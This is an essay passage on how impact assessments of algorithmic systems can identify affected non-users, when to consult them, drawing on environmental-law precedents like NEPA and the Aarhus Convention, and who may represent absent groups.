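The second step takes the most imagination. *Identify Indirect Stakeholders* (Teeters, 2022) describes a one-hour exercise in which small groups sketch how a project could reach people outside it, such as from a course for teachers to their pupils and then to the pupils' parents. Participants then choose two or three of the affected groups and list the likely benefits and concerns for each. In a health project for children under five, the team used this kind of thinking to identify the children's teenage siblings, who would hear advice about weight meant for toddlers, and adapted its message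 for them. Two or three groups would be too few for a city's camera network, but a busy office might find an hour for the exercise.

The Futures Wheel can identify more indirect effects. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes how a team writes a trend in the middle of a page, such as an AI product becoming mainstream, and asks what would happen next. The answers form a ring around the trend, and the team repeats the question until it has three rings. It adds an effect to the first ring only if everyone agrees that the effect is plausible. This rule excludes far-fetched effects, but it also lets a manager who is unfamiliar with the affected people's daily lives veto a real one. In an impact assessment, it would be safer to keep the disputed effect and mark it as uncertain.

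A path with three links, each 80% likely given the one before, holds only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). An assessor should therefore record the weakest link, which is usually the one worth checking. A low probability alone is a poor reason to drop a group, since the harm may be grave.

The fifth step comes from environmental law. The 1978 NEPA regulations allowed agencies to set minor issues aside during scoping but required them to explain briefly why. A short list of exclusions gives outsiders something specific to dispute. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the assessor considered the bus passengers and dismissed them or never thought of them.

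### Indirect and secondary stakeholders

Value sensitive design, which the information scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, makes this search part of the design work. Designers identify the direct and indirect stakeholders, then study what each group cares about. In one early project, Friedman's team pointed a camera at a public plaza and showed the live picture on large screens in nearby offices. The office workers were the direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza were the indirect ones. The researchers surveyed 750 of the passers-by in the plaza. More women than men had concerns about the camera, so "passers-by" was too broad a category.

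*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction in a toolkit for very large online platforms, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires to assess risks to fundamental rights. The assessor first splits the platform into subsystems, such as the one that recommends posts and the one that moderates them. For each subsystem, the assessor records who is affected, directly or indirectly, and how well those people could cope. This helps because a group that seems remote from the platform as a whole may be closely affected by one part of it. One test scenario concerns sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent. The person in the picture may never have opened an account, but depends heavily on how the moderation system treats repeated uploads. The entries on how well people could cope are weaker because, as Sekwenz and colleagues acknowledge,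 assessors will have to rely on assumptions.

Ajmani and colleagues define a "secondary stakeholder" as someone who influences AI systems without having a direct contract with one, so the term isn't a synonym for "indirect stakeholder". They interviewed twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers. One, a volunteer forum moderator, knew that companies were training language models on her forum, and saw no way to refuse except by leaving the community. On this definition a resident of Leonia isn't a secondary stakeholder, because she has no influence on the navigation app. The term therefore can't replace "affected non-user". But the interviews do suggest also looking for affected people among those whose writing, pictures or paid labour went into a system. An illustrator whose drawings helped to train an image generator may lose work to it without ever using it.

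### A routing app, worked through

Suppose a company plans to update its navigation app so that, when the main road through a town is slow, the app sends drivers along a parallel residential street. The table applies the five steps to this case.

| Group | Path from the app to the group | How sure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who use the app | The app offers a faster route and they take it | Nearly certain, and the company's own data would show it | Users, so the company already hears from them |
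| Other drivers | Diverted cars queue where the shortcut rejoins the main road | Likely; traffic counts would settle it | Include |
| Residents of the shortcut | More cars bring noise, exhaust and blocked driveways | Likely at rush hour, given what happened in Leonia | Include |
| Residents of the main road | Some cars leave their road | Uncertain, because other drivers may fill the space | Include as possible beneficiaries |
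| Schoolchildren and their parents | Diverted cars reach the school crossing as lessons begin | Likely if rush hour and the school run overlap | Include, and ask the school for its times |
| Bus passengers | A bus can't leave its route, so it waits in the new queue | Likely where the bus shares the street | Include those routes only |
| People waiting for an ambulance or fire engine | Crews lose time in a narrow, crowded street | Uncertain and rare, but possibly fatal | Include, and ask the emergency services |
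| Shopkeepers on the main road | Fewer potential customers drive past | Weak, because few people stop to shop in a rush-hour queue | Leave out, and reconsider if traders report losses |

The company's data covers the first row well but barely covers the others. Most of the missing information is easy to get, though. For example, a school can provide the time lessons begin, and a bus operator can provide its timetable.

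Following a path to its end can also change which group the assessment names. Emergency services are the right body to consult about a delay, but the patient waiting for help bears it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* suggests considering people who benefit from a system in unintended ways, alongside those whom it may harm now or much later. Here, that includes residents of the main road, and counting only the residents of the shortcut would make the update look worse than it is. Residents of the main road have put up with the traffic for years and may also be poorer.

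### Using crowds, models and incident records to find gaps

A small team will miss some of a system's effects, and asking strangers is one remedy. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) tested how much strangers add. The study used short descriptions of 745 algorithms from US government documents. Up to five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had already read each description, rated how far the algorithm could harm society, and explained their ratings. After removing low-quality explanations, the researchers used software to group the remaining 2,560 into 53 topics, which they merged by hand into 21. On average, one worker's explanation covered three topics. Two workers together covered 5, three covered 6.5, four covered 7.8 and five covered 8.7.

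Some reviewers traced effects to people outside the system. One algorithm selected factories for inspection, presumably for safety. Reviewers pointed out that an unnecessary closure could leave factory workers without jobs and health insurance. Reviewers of a tool that could put employees on leave considered the employees' families.

The numbers somewhat overstate how well the method works. Three of the 21 topics are "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so an added topic isn't always a new impact. Only a fifth of the algorithms had five usable explanations. More importantly for non-users, the topics are mostly impacts, such as privacy or financial costs. The only group of people among them is children, who came up in 0.9% of the ratings. Barnett and Diakopoulos suggest asking more specific questions in future. "Who else would notice if this went wrong, or if it went right?" would be a good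 one to try.

Language models can produce a list even faster. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that developers use while writing prompts for a language model. It draws a tree that runs from the planned application to its possible uses, the stakeholders in each use, and the harms each stakeholder might suffer. A language model drafts every branch, and the developer can edit, delete or add branches. The tool was a response to developers overlooking harms. Of ten people at Google who built prototypes with language models, all six without expertise in responsible AI said they did not usually think about harms while writing prompts.

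In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) automate the search for further groups with a technique called snowballing. They begin with a short list of roles such as developer, end user and regulator. For each role, a language model names others who affect the system or are affected by it. The tool repeats this with the new roles until no more appear or it reaches a set number of rounds. Software merges roles with similar descriptions, which stops the list from growing forever but could also merge "residents of the shortcut" with "residents of the main road", whose interests conflict.

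The tool then simulates these stakeholders, has them suggest risks, and ranks the risks by each stakeholder's position in the network. Betweenness centrality, which counts how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others, worked best. It favours roles that connect separate groups, and it found more novel risks. But many affected non-users have roles that lie only at the ends of paths, and these roles have a betweenness of zero. An assessor would do better to use the list of roles and ignore the ranking.

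Tests of AI help have given mixed results. Zhou and colleagues gave some teams of young chatbot users a list of risks from their tool, and others a list from AI practitioners. Teams with the tool's list then identified more risks, especially systemic ones. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 people and found that AI help improved the assessment of a companion chatbot but did little for that of a system that allocates donated kidneys. Public bodies often deploy specialised systems like the kidney one. Prompts can also make a model look more perceptive than it is. The model in *ECHO* included society at large and other companies in the industry in its list for a hiring tool, but its instructions already contained a worked example about a bank that named society and other banks. A drafted list is still a useful reminder that a group exists, but hearing from the group is far more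 useful.

Records of past harm provide an outside check on who is affected. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the system. These included people whose faces appeared in fake pornography, and magazines that had to stop taking submissions because machine-written stories had overwhelmed their editors. However, an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harm fell on the person interacting with the system. The share of harm that falls on non-users evidently depends on the type of AI.

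Li and colleagues also found that harm to non-users came mostly from how people used the systems, often maliciously, while technical failures such as invented facts mostly hurt users. An assessor who starts from possible malfunctions will therefore tend to find affected users. Starting from what the system changes when it works, as in the first step above, should find more non-users. However, incident databases define an incident as a single event, so gradual harm, such as a street getting slightly busier every month, will probably never appear in them.

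### What the visa triage assessment missed

Another way to check an official assessment is to compare it with what people say when no official is asking. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) did this for a tool that Canada's immigration department uses on visitor visa applications from abroad. The tool sorts applications by complexity and can automatically approve the eligibility of routine applicants. It can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes every final decision. The department's algorithmic impact assessment rated the tool Level II, "moderate impact", and its effect on people's rights and freedoms "little to no impact".

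The researchers read this assessment and a government peer review of the tool. They then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada and used software to sort them into 42 clusters. Three clusters, about 5% of the posts, dealt specifically with visitor visas, and the researchers read these closely.

Many of the posts were about waiting. One applicant had seen the official processing time rise from around 210 days to over 390. People compared notes to estimate their own dates, because a job offer was about to lapse or a wedding was coming up. One woman applied for visas for her parents and brother, and the department refused them. She applied again for her parents after learning that she was pregnant. With the baby due in November, she asked strangers whether to try a different visa or wait a year, in case another refusal counted against the family later.

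The official form had little room for any of this, since only nine of its 65 risk questions invite a long written answer. The department justified its low rating by citing the tool's limited role and its compliance with the law. Das and colleagues conclude that impact assessments neglect time as a source of harm and how the effects of a delay spread through a family.

The department could fairly reply that its assessment covers a sorting tool, and that the study doesn't show the tool caused the delays. The tool is meant to shorten waits, and it may well do so for routine cases. But Das and colleagues argue that people with complicated cases, who often have the most at stake, benefit little. That seems plausible, but Reddit posts can't establish it, and the people who write them aren't a representative sample of applicants.

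The study also concerns applicants, so it bears on non-users only indirectly. The pregnant woman filed the applications herself. Her partner and the baby are closer to being affected non-users, but the researchers did not hear from them. However, the posts constantly mention such people as the reason a date matters. An assessor could read a few hundred posts in a day or two and note every person mentioned who isn't applying.

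### How far out to look

Visa applicants and their families may live thousands of miles from the office that assesses the tool. Environmental assessors deal with distance by choosing a separate study area for each effect. A motorway's noise may matter for a few hundred metres, while its runoff can travel down a whole river. US guidance from 1997 advised agencies to draw the boundary around the thing at risk, such as a watershed, instead of around the project. For the routing app, this would mean studying the town's street network, including streets where few people have the app.

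The 1978 NEPA regulations also required agencies to look beyond direct effects. Indirect effects happen later or further away but are still reasonably foreseeable, such as the houses and shops that follow a new road. Cumulative effects result from a project combined with other activities, whoever is responsible for them. The Supreme Court has since narrowed how far agencies must look, but both ideas suit algorithms well. For example, three navigation companies might each truthfully report a minor effect because their own app adds only a few cars a minute to a street, while the residents live with the combined traffic from all three.

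An assessment drawn too narrowly can leave out the main effect. In the early 1980s the US Forest Service assessed a planned road in an Idaho forest and found no significant impact, but it had left out the logging that the road was for. A federal appeals court ruled in 1985 that the agency had to assess the road and the logging together. A council could make the same mistake by assessing a camera network without the arrests and searches that follow its alerts.

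A national border is an especially convenient place to end an assessment, because the people on the other side don't vote in the country conducting it. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty mainly among European countries, addresses this for large projects such as power stations and motorways. If a project is likely to cause significant harm across a border, the country planning it must notify the affected country no later than it informs its own public. It must also give people in the affected area the same opportunity to take part in the assessment as its own public. Britain didn't notify its neighbours about the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, because it considered significant effects abroad unlikely. In 2016 the treaty's compliance committee found that Britain had breached the convention, because a severe accident could not be ruled out.

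The four AI regimes compared above have no equivalent duty. Canada at least publishes its visa assessment, but nobody has to tell people in Lagos or Manila that it exists. Formal notice between governments would be excessive for most software. A visa office could instead put a link to the assessment and an address for comments on the application page, in the languages its applicants speak. A routing company could write to the next town before sending cars there.

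### Neighbours of data centres

The hardest boundary question is whether an algorithmic assessment should cover people who live near the hardware that runs the system. Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, argue that it should. They hold that an algorithm is inseparable from the society and natural surroundings it operates in, and that whoever limits an assessment to the software is exercising power. They want assessments tied to particular places, and they object to treating a system's carbon footprint as its whole environmental impact. This objection is strong for neighbours, such as the residents of Boxtown, because a carbon total is the same wherever the turbines stand and so doesn't show who lives near them.

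However, a council that rents a chatbot usually doesn't know which data centre runs it, and the location may change from hour to hour. One data centre serves thousands of customers, and the council's share of its pollution is tiny. Thousands of separate assessments, each describing the same neighbourhood in a paragraph copied from the supplier, would help nobody. Environmental assessment is also better suited than algorithmic impact assessment to a fixed site that gives off exhaust and noise.

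That last argument works only where an environmental assessment takes place. NEPA covers the actions of federal agencies, so it often doesn't apply to a private data centre on private land. In Memphis, xAI began running turbines in 2024. The county treated them as temporary and issued an air permit, covering fifteen of them, only in July 2025. Incident databases do little to make up for missing assessments. Li and colleagues traced only three of the 499 incidents they studied to the resources that generative AI consumes.

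Whoever causes a data centre to be built should have the duty to assess its effects on neighbours. A company that builds or commissions one for its own models knows where it is and how it gets its power, and should do the assessment before construction, with the hearings that a power station of the same size would require. A deployer that only rents computing power should name its supplier and link to the supplier's site assessments, or record that none exist. If its contract is large enough to require new capacity, the deployer's own assessment should also cover the neighbours, because its decision is part of the reason that capacity is built.

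## Deciding when to consult

After finding the people a system affects, an assessor has to decide when to consult them. Residents who hear about a data centre before the company buys the land can argue about the site. Once the data centre is running, they know how loud the turbines are, but they can argue about little more than silencers and filters.

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are obvious, changing it has become slow and expensive.

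*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the evidence available to an assessor before and after a system's launch. Before launch, the assessor can draw on earlier uses of similar systems, tests, and records of how the developers built the system. After launch, the assessor can observe it in the field, interview people and measure outcomes. Supporters of early assessment say that the design can still change, and that in environmental cases the debate before construction is an essential chance to object. Supporters of late assessment reply that the effects nobody could predict are likely to be the most important.

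Non-users may not realise that an early consultation concerns them. A driver can picture using a new navigation app, but someone who lives on a quiet street has little reason to answer a notice about one. Late consultation solves this problem because residents can already see the extra traffic. By then, however, the organisation has signed contracts, trained staff and announced a date, so officials have strong reasons to set aside even a good objection.

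### What people can still change

Suppose a police force is considering live facial recognition for a shopping district. The people who would walk past the cameras could be consulted at any of six stages.

| Moment | What is known about the effects | What people can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to automate | The problem the force wants to solve, and other cities' experience | Whether to have the system at all, and what else to spend the money on |
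| Buying | Vendors' claims and test results | The choice of product and the contract's terms, such as the cost of leaving early |
| Design | Planned camera sites, watchlist and alert threshold | All of these, within what the product allows |
| Pilot | Real effects, but on few people and for a short time | Settings and safeguards, and whether to continue if the force has kept that choice open |
| Launch | Pilot results, but little about slow effects such as people avoiding the area | Signs, complaint routes and perhaps the date |
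| Major update or contract renewal | The effects of the system in use | Whatever the update changes and, at renewal, whether to keep the system |

Consultation loses the most influence when the force buys the system. Before the purchase, the force can follow advice not to buy at no cost, but afterwards following it would waste public money. A rule that only requires consultation "before launch" ignores this difference. Data & Society makes the same point about privacy assessments, which an agency can start at any time before launch, leading critics to worry that the results arrive too late to affect the design.

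A pilot produces evidence before a police force fully commits to a system, but it also scans thousands of people before anyone has asked them. A force that has bought the cameras and trained the officers will be inclined to call the pilot a success. It would help to publish beforehand what result would end the pilot.

Contract renewal deserves more attention as a time to consult affected non-users. By then the system's effects are known, and the money for the next few years is not yet committed. This almost removes the usual trade-off between knowing the effects and still being able to act on them.

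### Two rounds of comment under NEPA

American environmental law handled the trade-off by requiring agencies to consult twice. Under the 1978 NEPA regulations, an agency planning a motorway first published a notice inviting anyone to say what the environmental study should cover, a stage called scoping. Later it published a draft of the study and gave the public at least 45 days to comment.

The two rounds produce different information. During scoping, the residents of a valley can report that their wells run low every August, or suggest a route that the engineers haven't considered. They can't dispute a noise forecast until the draft comes out, because none exists yet. By then the agency has spent a year or more on the routes it chose to study, and it is less open to a new one.

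The regulations also tried to stop agencies from making decisions before studying their effects. Agencies had to start the statement early enough that it would not be used to "rationalize or justify decisions already made". Until they had recorded a decision, they could not take steps that limited the choice of reasonable alternatives.

### When all options are open

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty to which the EU and most European countries belong, has a stricter rule about timing. Article 6(4) requires "early public participation, when all options are open" for power stations, landfills and other large projects. Members of the public can complain to the treaty's compliance committee, which publishes findings and recommendations but cannot cancel a permit.

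*Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the committee's interpretations of those words. The options include the "zero option" of not going ahead. The authority must be free to refuse the project entirely, and a legal power to refuse is not enough if authorities hardly ever use it. Officials may promote the option they prefer as long as the public can challenge it and propose others, though the public has no veto.

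Borssele, a Dutch nuclear power plant, is the most instructive case. It opened in 1973 with an indefinite licence and a safety report that assumed a working life of 40 years. Governments tried to set a closing date of 2004 and later one of 2013, but the operator refused and said it would be owed full compensation. In July 2006 the government instead signed a contract with the operator to close the plant by the end of 2033. If the government forced it to close earlier for any reason except safety, the government would pay for the operator's losses, including lost profits. Parliament wrote the 2033 date into law in 2010. Until then, only selected groups had been able to comment.

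The general public was consulted in October 2012, after the operator applied to extend the plant's design lifetime. People had six weeks to comment in writing, by email or in person, and could attend an information evening in a nearby town. The minister grouped the comments and answered them in a format that the committee later recommended to other countries. But people who did not want the plant to run for another twenty years learned that "the date of shutdown has already been decided".

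The Dutch government should have given the public a say before it signed the 2006 contract, according to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's *Findings and recommendations with regard to communication ACCC/C/2014/104* (2019). The government argued that the contract had only put a limit on an unlimited licence, but the Committee found that it had given the operator a new, enforceable right, and that a power to refuse on safety grounds alone did not leave all options open. The duty to consult applied even though, as ClientEarth's *New findings* (2019) points out, the agreement was a contract and not a permit.

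The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee reached its decision in October 2018, more than five years after the minister approved the extension for the Borssele nuclear plant, and the plant kept running. The government then proposed to make its standard public procedure compulsory whenever a nuclear plant's lifetime changes. The committee's *First progress review of the implementation of the Committee's findings and recommendations* (2020) called this a positive step but not enough, because the government had followed the same procedure in 2012 and that procedure had come too late. The government now wants to extend the plant's life again. This time, according to Commissie mer's *Lifetime extension for the Borssele nuclear power plant* (2025), the environmental consequences must be investigated before parliament decides whether to change the law.

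At Mochovce in Slovakia, the public was consulted even later. The original construction permit for two more reactors dated from 1986. In 2008 the nuclear regulator approved changes to the project and refused to let Greenpeace take part. An environmental assessment with a public hearing followed in 2009, but Greenpeace objected in *Comments on the EIA report Mochovce 3 4* that construction was already under way. In theory, the regulator could still refuse an operating permit, but the committee gave this little weight because political and commercial pressure makes it unrealistic to block a reactor over its design once it exists.

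Greenpeace also sued. The Slovak Spectator's *ÚJD loses permit for Mochovce* (2013) reported that the Slovak Supreme Court revoked the amended permit in August 2013. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the regulator had to reopen the procedure and said it would give Greenpeace access to over 100,000 pages of documents, but construction could continue in the meantime. In the Vienna Review's *Greenpeace vs. Mochovce* (2013), a representative of the regulator ruled out halting the work for the time being and said that finishing the reactors was in the public interest. The first of the two reactors began supplying electricity in early 2023, although Greenpeace had won both before the committee and in court.

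The wording of a consultation can also make an open option look closed. Lithuania consulted the public on a high-voltage line in a decree entitled "overhead power line", with brochures that described only an above-ground line. An underground cable was still legally possible, but the committee found that the documents presented the choice as already made. Consultation documents have to show people which options are still open. A police force makes the same mistake if it asks for views on its "new facial recognition cameras", because the phrase implies that it has already decided to use them.

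These cases concern large industrial projects, and the convention does not apply to software as such. They are still useful for judging AI rules because they show how a commitment made before the official decision, such as the signed contract at Borssele or the half-finished building at Mochovce, can make a later consultation meaningless.

### American practice since 2025

In the United States, the two-round system has weakened. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that required the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to issue its NEPA regulations. The council withdrew them the next month, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026.

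The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* lists seven bodies that changed their own NEPA rules on 3 July 2025: the Departments of the Interior, Energy, Defense, Transportation, Agriculture and Commerce, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The new procedures generally follow a template the council drafted that April, which makes publishing a draft impact statement optional. Several agencies replaced binding rules with guidance. The Department of the Interior has since finalized its interim rule with minor changes and keeps most of its procedures in a handbook.

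The changes are not uniform. For example, a separate law still provides for public comment on draft statements for highways. So in late 2026, whether residents can comment on a draft depends largely on the agency in charge and what it chooses to do.

NEPA itself still requires an early round of public comment. Since Congress amended it in 2023, an agency must ask the public for comments on alternatives and effects when it gives notice that it will prepare an impact statement. But residents may lose the chance to check the agency's findings before they become final.

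The council's own consultation on withdrawing the rules began only after it had issued the interim rule. It received about 108,000 submissions, of which it classed some 90,000 as form letters and 457 as unique comments. Some commenters called the exercise meaningless because the rule was due to take effect fifteen days after the comment period closed. The council replied that the law had not required it to consult, and adopted the rule unchanged. Its main reason was that, without the 1977 order, it lacked the legal power to bind other agencies, and no comment about the value of public participation could have changed that.

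There is a serious case for speed. Supporters of the withdrawal told the council that agencies know their own programmes best, and that opponents of development had used NEPA to stall useful infrastructure. In May 2025 the Supreme Court complained that agencies afraid of lawsuits were taking more and more time to write increasingly long statements. Delay also harms non-users, such as people who live beside a congested road while an agency studies the railway that would relieve it. According to the council's figures for 2010 to 2018, the average impact statement took four and a half years, with roughly a third of that between the draft and the final version.

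Opposing commenters warned that rescinding the NEPA regulations would cause confusion, more litigation, delays and weaker environmental review. The council called many of these harms speculative, according to JD Supra's *CEQ Finalizes Rescission of NEPA Implementing Regulations*. It is too early to know whether litigation will increase. But a draft round lets a local resident point out an error in a map while the agency can still correct it quietly.

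The argument that consultation takes too long is also weaker for AI systems than for motorways. Most of the time between a draft NEPA statement and its final version goes into revising a very long document. A welfare office's assessment might run to thirty pages, and three or four weeks of comment would add little to a purchase that takes a year. Developers who update a product every fortnight have a stronger objection, since no organisation can consult on every release. They should consult on changes that alter who bears the effects, such as when a navigation app starts sending traffic down streets it used to avoid.

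### How AI rules compare

The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) comes late by the Aarhus standard, because it is due only before first use. By then, a public body that buys its software has often run the tender, signed the contract, installed the system and trained its staff. If the contract has four years to run and a heavy exit charge, the body is in much the same position as the Dutch government after 2006. It can refuse to switch the system on, but it will have to pay. The data protection impact assessment, which is due before processing begins, has the same weakness.

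However, these rules set only a deadline. A council can start its FRIA while writing the tender, and it can list the people a welfare-fraud detector would affect before it knows which product it will buy. The AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal put the assessment before the agency commits to a system, and the AI Act would be stronger if it did the same.

Canada does somewhat better on timing. Its two assessments, at the start of design and before production, resemble NEPA's two rounds. But according to the Government of Canada, the revised assessment is the one to publish as the final results, so while the early assessment can improve the system, outsiders have no guaranteed chance to read it while the design is still open. The early results also guide the department's consultation during implementation, but by then the department has normally decided to automate.

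Departments must consult their own lawyers much sooner, before they develop or buy anything. The government says this is because the legal risks depend heavily on the design, the context and the type of decision. The risks to a claimant's family depend on the same things.

Consulting before a purchase is difficult because there is no product to describe. A question about "the use of AI in council services" is so vague that hardly anyone could answer it usefully. Nuclear planners have had the same problem. A Czech assessment of new reactors went ahead before the authorities knew which design they would use, so it described an "envelope" for the eventual plant. The Aarhus committee accepted this on the condition that the public could take part again when the exact design was under consideration.

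A police force could do the same with cameras. Before the tender, it would publish the limits of what it might buy: at most ten sites, a watchlist confined to people wanted for violent crimes, immediate deletion of everyone else's image, and no stops unless an officer has personally checked the match. Shoppers and traders could argue about those limits, or about having cameras at all. Vendors would then bid within the limits. Once the force knew the product and the likely sites, it would consult people again, and the contract should let it withdraw cheaply if this revealed a serious problem. Talking to vendors beforehand would not be a problem in itself. In another Dutch case, the committee found that a municipality's agreement "in principle" to cooperate with a wind-farm developer had left the choice of site open.

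Borssele also supports consulting at renewal. The Dutch government argued that nothing about the plant's operation had changed, but the committee replied that how long a plant may run is an operating condition. In a Spanish case, the committee treated an extension of just over two years as more than minimal. On that reasoning, a city that renews a camera contract for three years is making a new decision about the people on the street, even if the vendor hasn't changed the software.

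### Tiering and models with unknown uses

An envelope works for a system with a known purpose, but the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one that runs a chatbot, can't list all its uses at release. The model may be used to draft school reports, sort tenants or advise farmers.

Environmental law uses tiering for plans whose details come later. Authorities make one broad assessment of a programme and then narrower assessments of the projects within it, which rely on the broad one instead of repeating it. A government might first assess whether to expand offshore drilling, then which areas to lease, and finally a particular well. Under the Aarhus Convention, authorities have some discretion over which options they discuss at each stage, and they needn't reopen a choice that the public has already helped to make. But if they permit a project at a given site without consulting anyone,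 consultation at later stages can't make up for it.

Tiered assessment can miss problems when a regulator treats a broad assessment as a reason to skip a specific one. In 2009 the US offshore regulator approved BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico without assessing the well separately. It relied on broader assessments, which were too general to examine that well closely and had treated a very large spill as unlikely. The well blew out a year later, killing eleven workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history.

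In a tiered system for AI, the provider would assess the model and each deployer would assess its own use. The AI Act already includes parts of this system. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks, some deployers must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and a deployer may rely on a provider's earlier assessment in similar cases. But tiering may not work well here, for three reasons.

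Many uses would have no second tier. Article 27 does not require a private landlord who picks tenants with a chatbot to assess anything, so if a provider leaves housing to the deployers, nobody will assess it. Deployers also have little power over the tier above them. A highway agency can revise its own programme if it finds a flaw, but a school that finds a flaw in a model can only complain or stop using it. The broad assessment would also go out of date quickly. Since 2023, NEPA has let agencies rely on one for five years without rechecking it, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise, but providers now replace their models far more often than that.

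It is also hard to say whom a provider should consult about a model that might affect anyone. The provider could start with people whose involvement doesn't depend on how customers use the model, such as the illustrators and forum moderators whose work goes into the training data, and the neighbours of a data centre built to train the model. The provider can find many of these people in advance, but it would have to consult them before training, because by release it has already used the illustrators' and moderators' work and run the data centre's turbines.

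Tiering is more promising for a family of systems with one purpose. A national police authority could assess live facial recognition once, consulting the public nationwide on whether police should use it and whom they may put on a watchlist. Each local force would then assess its own sites and consult the people who pass them, including people going to a mosque or clinic. The national authority would have to state in its assessment which questions it leaves to local forces, and no force should be able to switch on a camera until it has answered them.

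## Choosing who speaks for people who are absent

Even a well-timed consultation gathers views only from people who respond, and affected non-users are less likely than most to do so. Many don't know that a system affects them, such as a shopper whose face a camera scans but doesn't store. Others are too scattered to organise, such as the relatives who depend on one visa office, who may live in sixty countries and never meet. Some don't yet exist as a group, such as next year's tenants in a city where landlords use pricing software.

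Ajmani and colleagues describe participation as a ladder on which people must first have enough information, then consent, and only then gain some power over the outcome. Developers usually inform the people they deal with directly, so non-users tend to lack the information they need to begin. One remedy is a proxy, a person or body that speaks for affected people who do not take part themselves. In *Cross-Cutting*, guidance from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, Kernell and Veiberg (2020) recommend that assessors talk to affected people directly where they can. They accept proxies where contact would endanger people, where trust has broken down, or where it is too early in a product's development to tell which individuals it will affect.

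### What makes someone a representative

Modern discussion of representation usually starts with the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's 1967 account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. Two formal elements connect a representative to the people represented. Authorisation is the process, such as an election, by which someone gains the standing to act for others. Accountability is the power of the people represented to punish or remove a representative who ignores them. Pitkin thought that neither element shows whether someone represents people well, which requires acting in their interest and responding to their wishes.

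The residents of Leonia had an authorised representative, because they elected the local government that closed their streets to app traffic. A visa applicant's mother in Lagos has no vote in Canada, so she cannot help vote anyone out of office there. She might still get a weaker form of accountability. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes punishing representatives from making them explain what they did and why, and any proxy can give that account, even one whom nobody can dismiss.

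*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) argues that Pitkin took the represented people too much for granted. It treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and others may reject. The claim has five parts. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is a picture of some real people, the referent. Suppose a police force invites the chair of a traders' association to discuss street cameras. The force is the maker and the chair is the subject. The object is "local people who want a safe high street", the referent is everyone who uses the street, and the audience is the city council. Another maker could have pictured the same people as worried about being watched.

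Saward uses the term "reading back" for people disputing how a representative portrays them. A claim can also silence them, because once the chair has spoken for the street, the council may see no need to hear anyone else. In principle, as Saward holds, the audience a claim invokes can always contest it, but a shopper who never learns of the chair's role cannot do so in practice. Fossen (2019) points out in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* that unelected representatives who define their own constituency are also neither authorised beforehand nor held accountable afterwards.

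The philosopher Wendy Salkin puts some of the responsibility on the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on her account, people can become informal representatives because an audience treats them that way, for example by inviting them to stand in for a group. Some don't want the role or don't know they have it. Salkin would let an audience do this only if it has good reason to think the person knows enough, the person is willing, the group has authorised the person or would do so, and no unanswered objection remains. An assessor who picks a proxy for non-users will nearly always have to rely on the claim that the group would authorise that person, which is also the easiest condition to interpret too loosely.

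### Who comes when anyone may

The simplest approach is to let anyone take part. The assessor then can't choose only sympathetic participants, and people may bring knowledge that nobody thought to ask for. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed US federal rules and used language models to trace their effects. They estimate that about 30% of commenters bring specialised knowledge. Among comments they linked to provisions an agency later added to a rule, 26% had their wording taken directly into the text.

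The weakness of an open invitation is that the people who accept it differ from those who don't. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, studied planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston between 2015 and 2017. From the minutes, they listed all 3,123 people who spoke about proposals to build more than one home. They found 2,580 of these speakers in the state's voter file and compared them with the other registered voters in the same towns.

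The speakers were 58.7 years old on average, compared with 50.9 for other voters, and 43% of them were women, compared with 51% of other voters. Speakers had also been registered at their address for longer (17 years compared with 12) and had voted in about half of elections, nearly twice the rate of other voters. The voter file doesn't record who owns a home, so the researchers looked up the 85 speakers from one town, Arlington, in the property register. They found that 78% of those speakers were homeowners, compared with 61% of the town.

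Of all the comments, 63% opposed the new housing and 14.6% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters across these towns chose to keep a state law that helps developers of affordable housing get around local zoning. The comparison is imperfect because a person can support affordable homes in general and sincerely object to one building. But the boards were deciding on particular buildings, so they mostly heard objections.

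Inviting a better mix of ages would probably not have changed this, because older speakers were no more likely than younger ones to oppose a project. Einstein and colleagues argue instead that the harms of a new block, such as traffic and lost light, fall on a few neighbours who can foresee them, while the benefits are spread thinly across everyone who might one day rent or buy in the region. The official notice also favours nearby property owners, because Massachusetts law requires towns to mail it to those on the tax list, so a tenant next door may get no letter.

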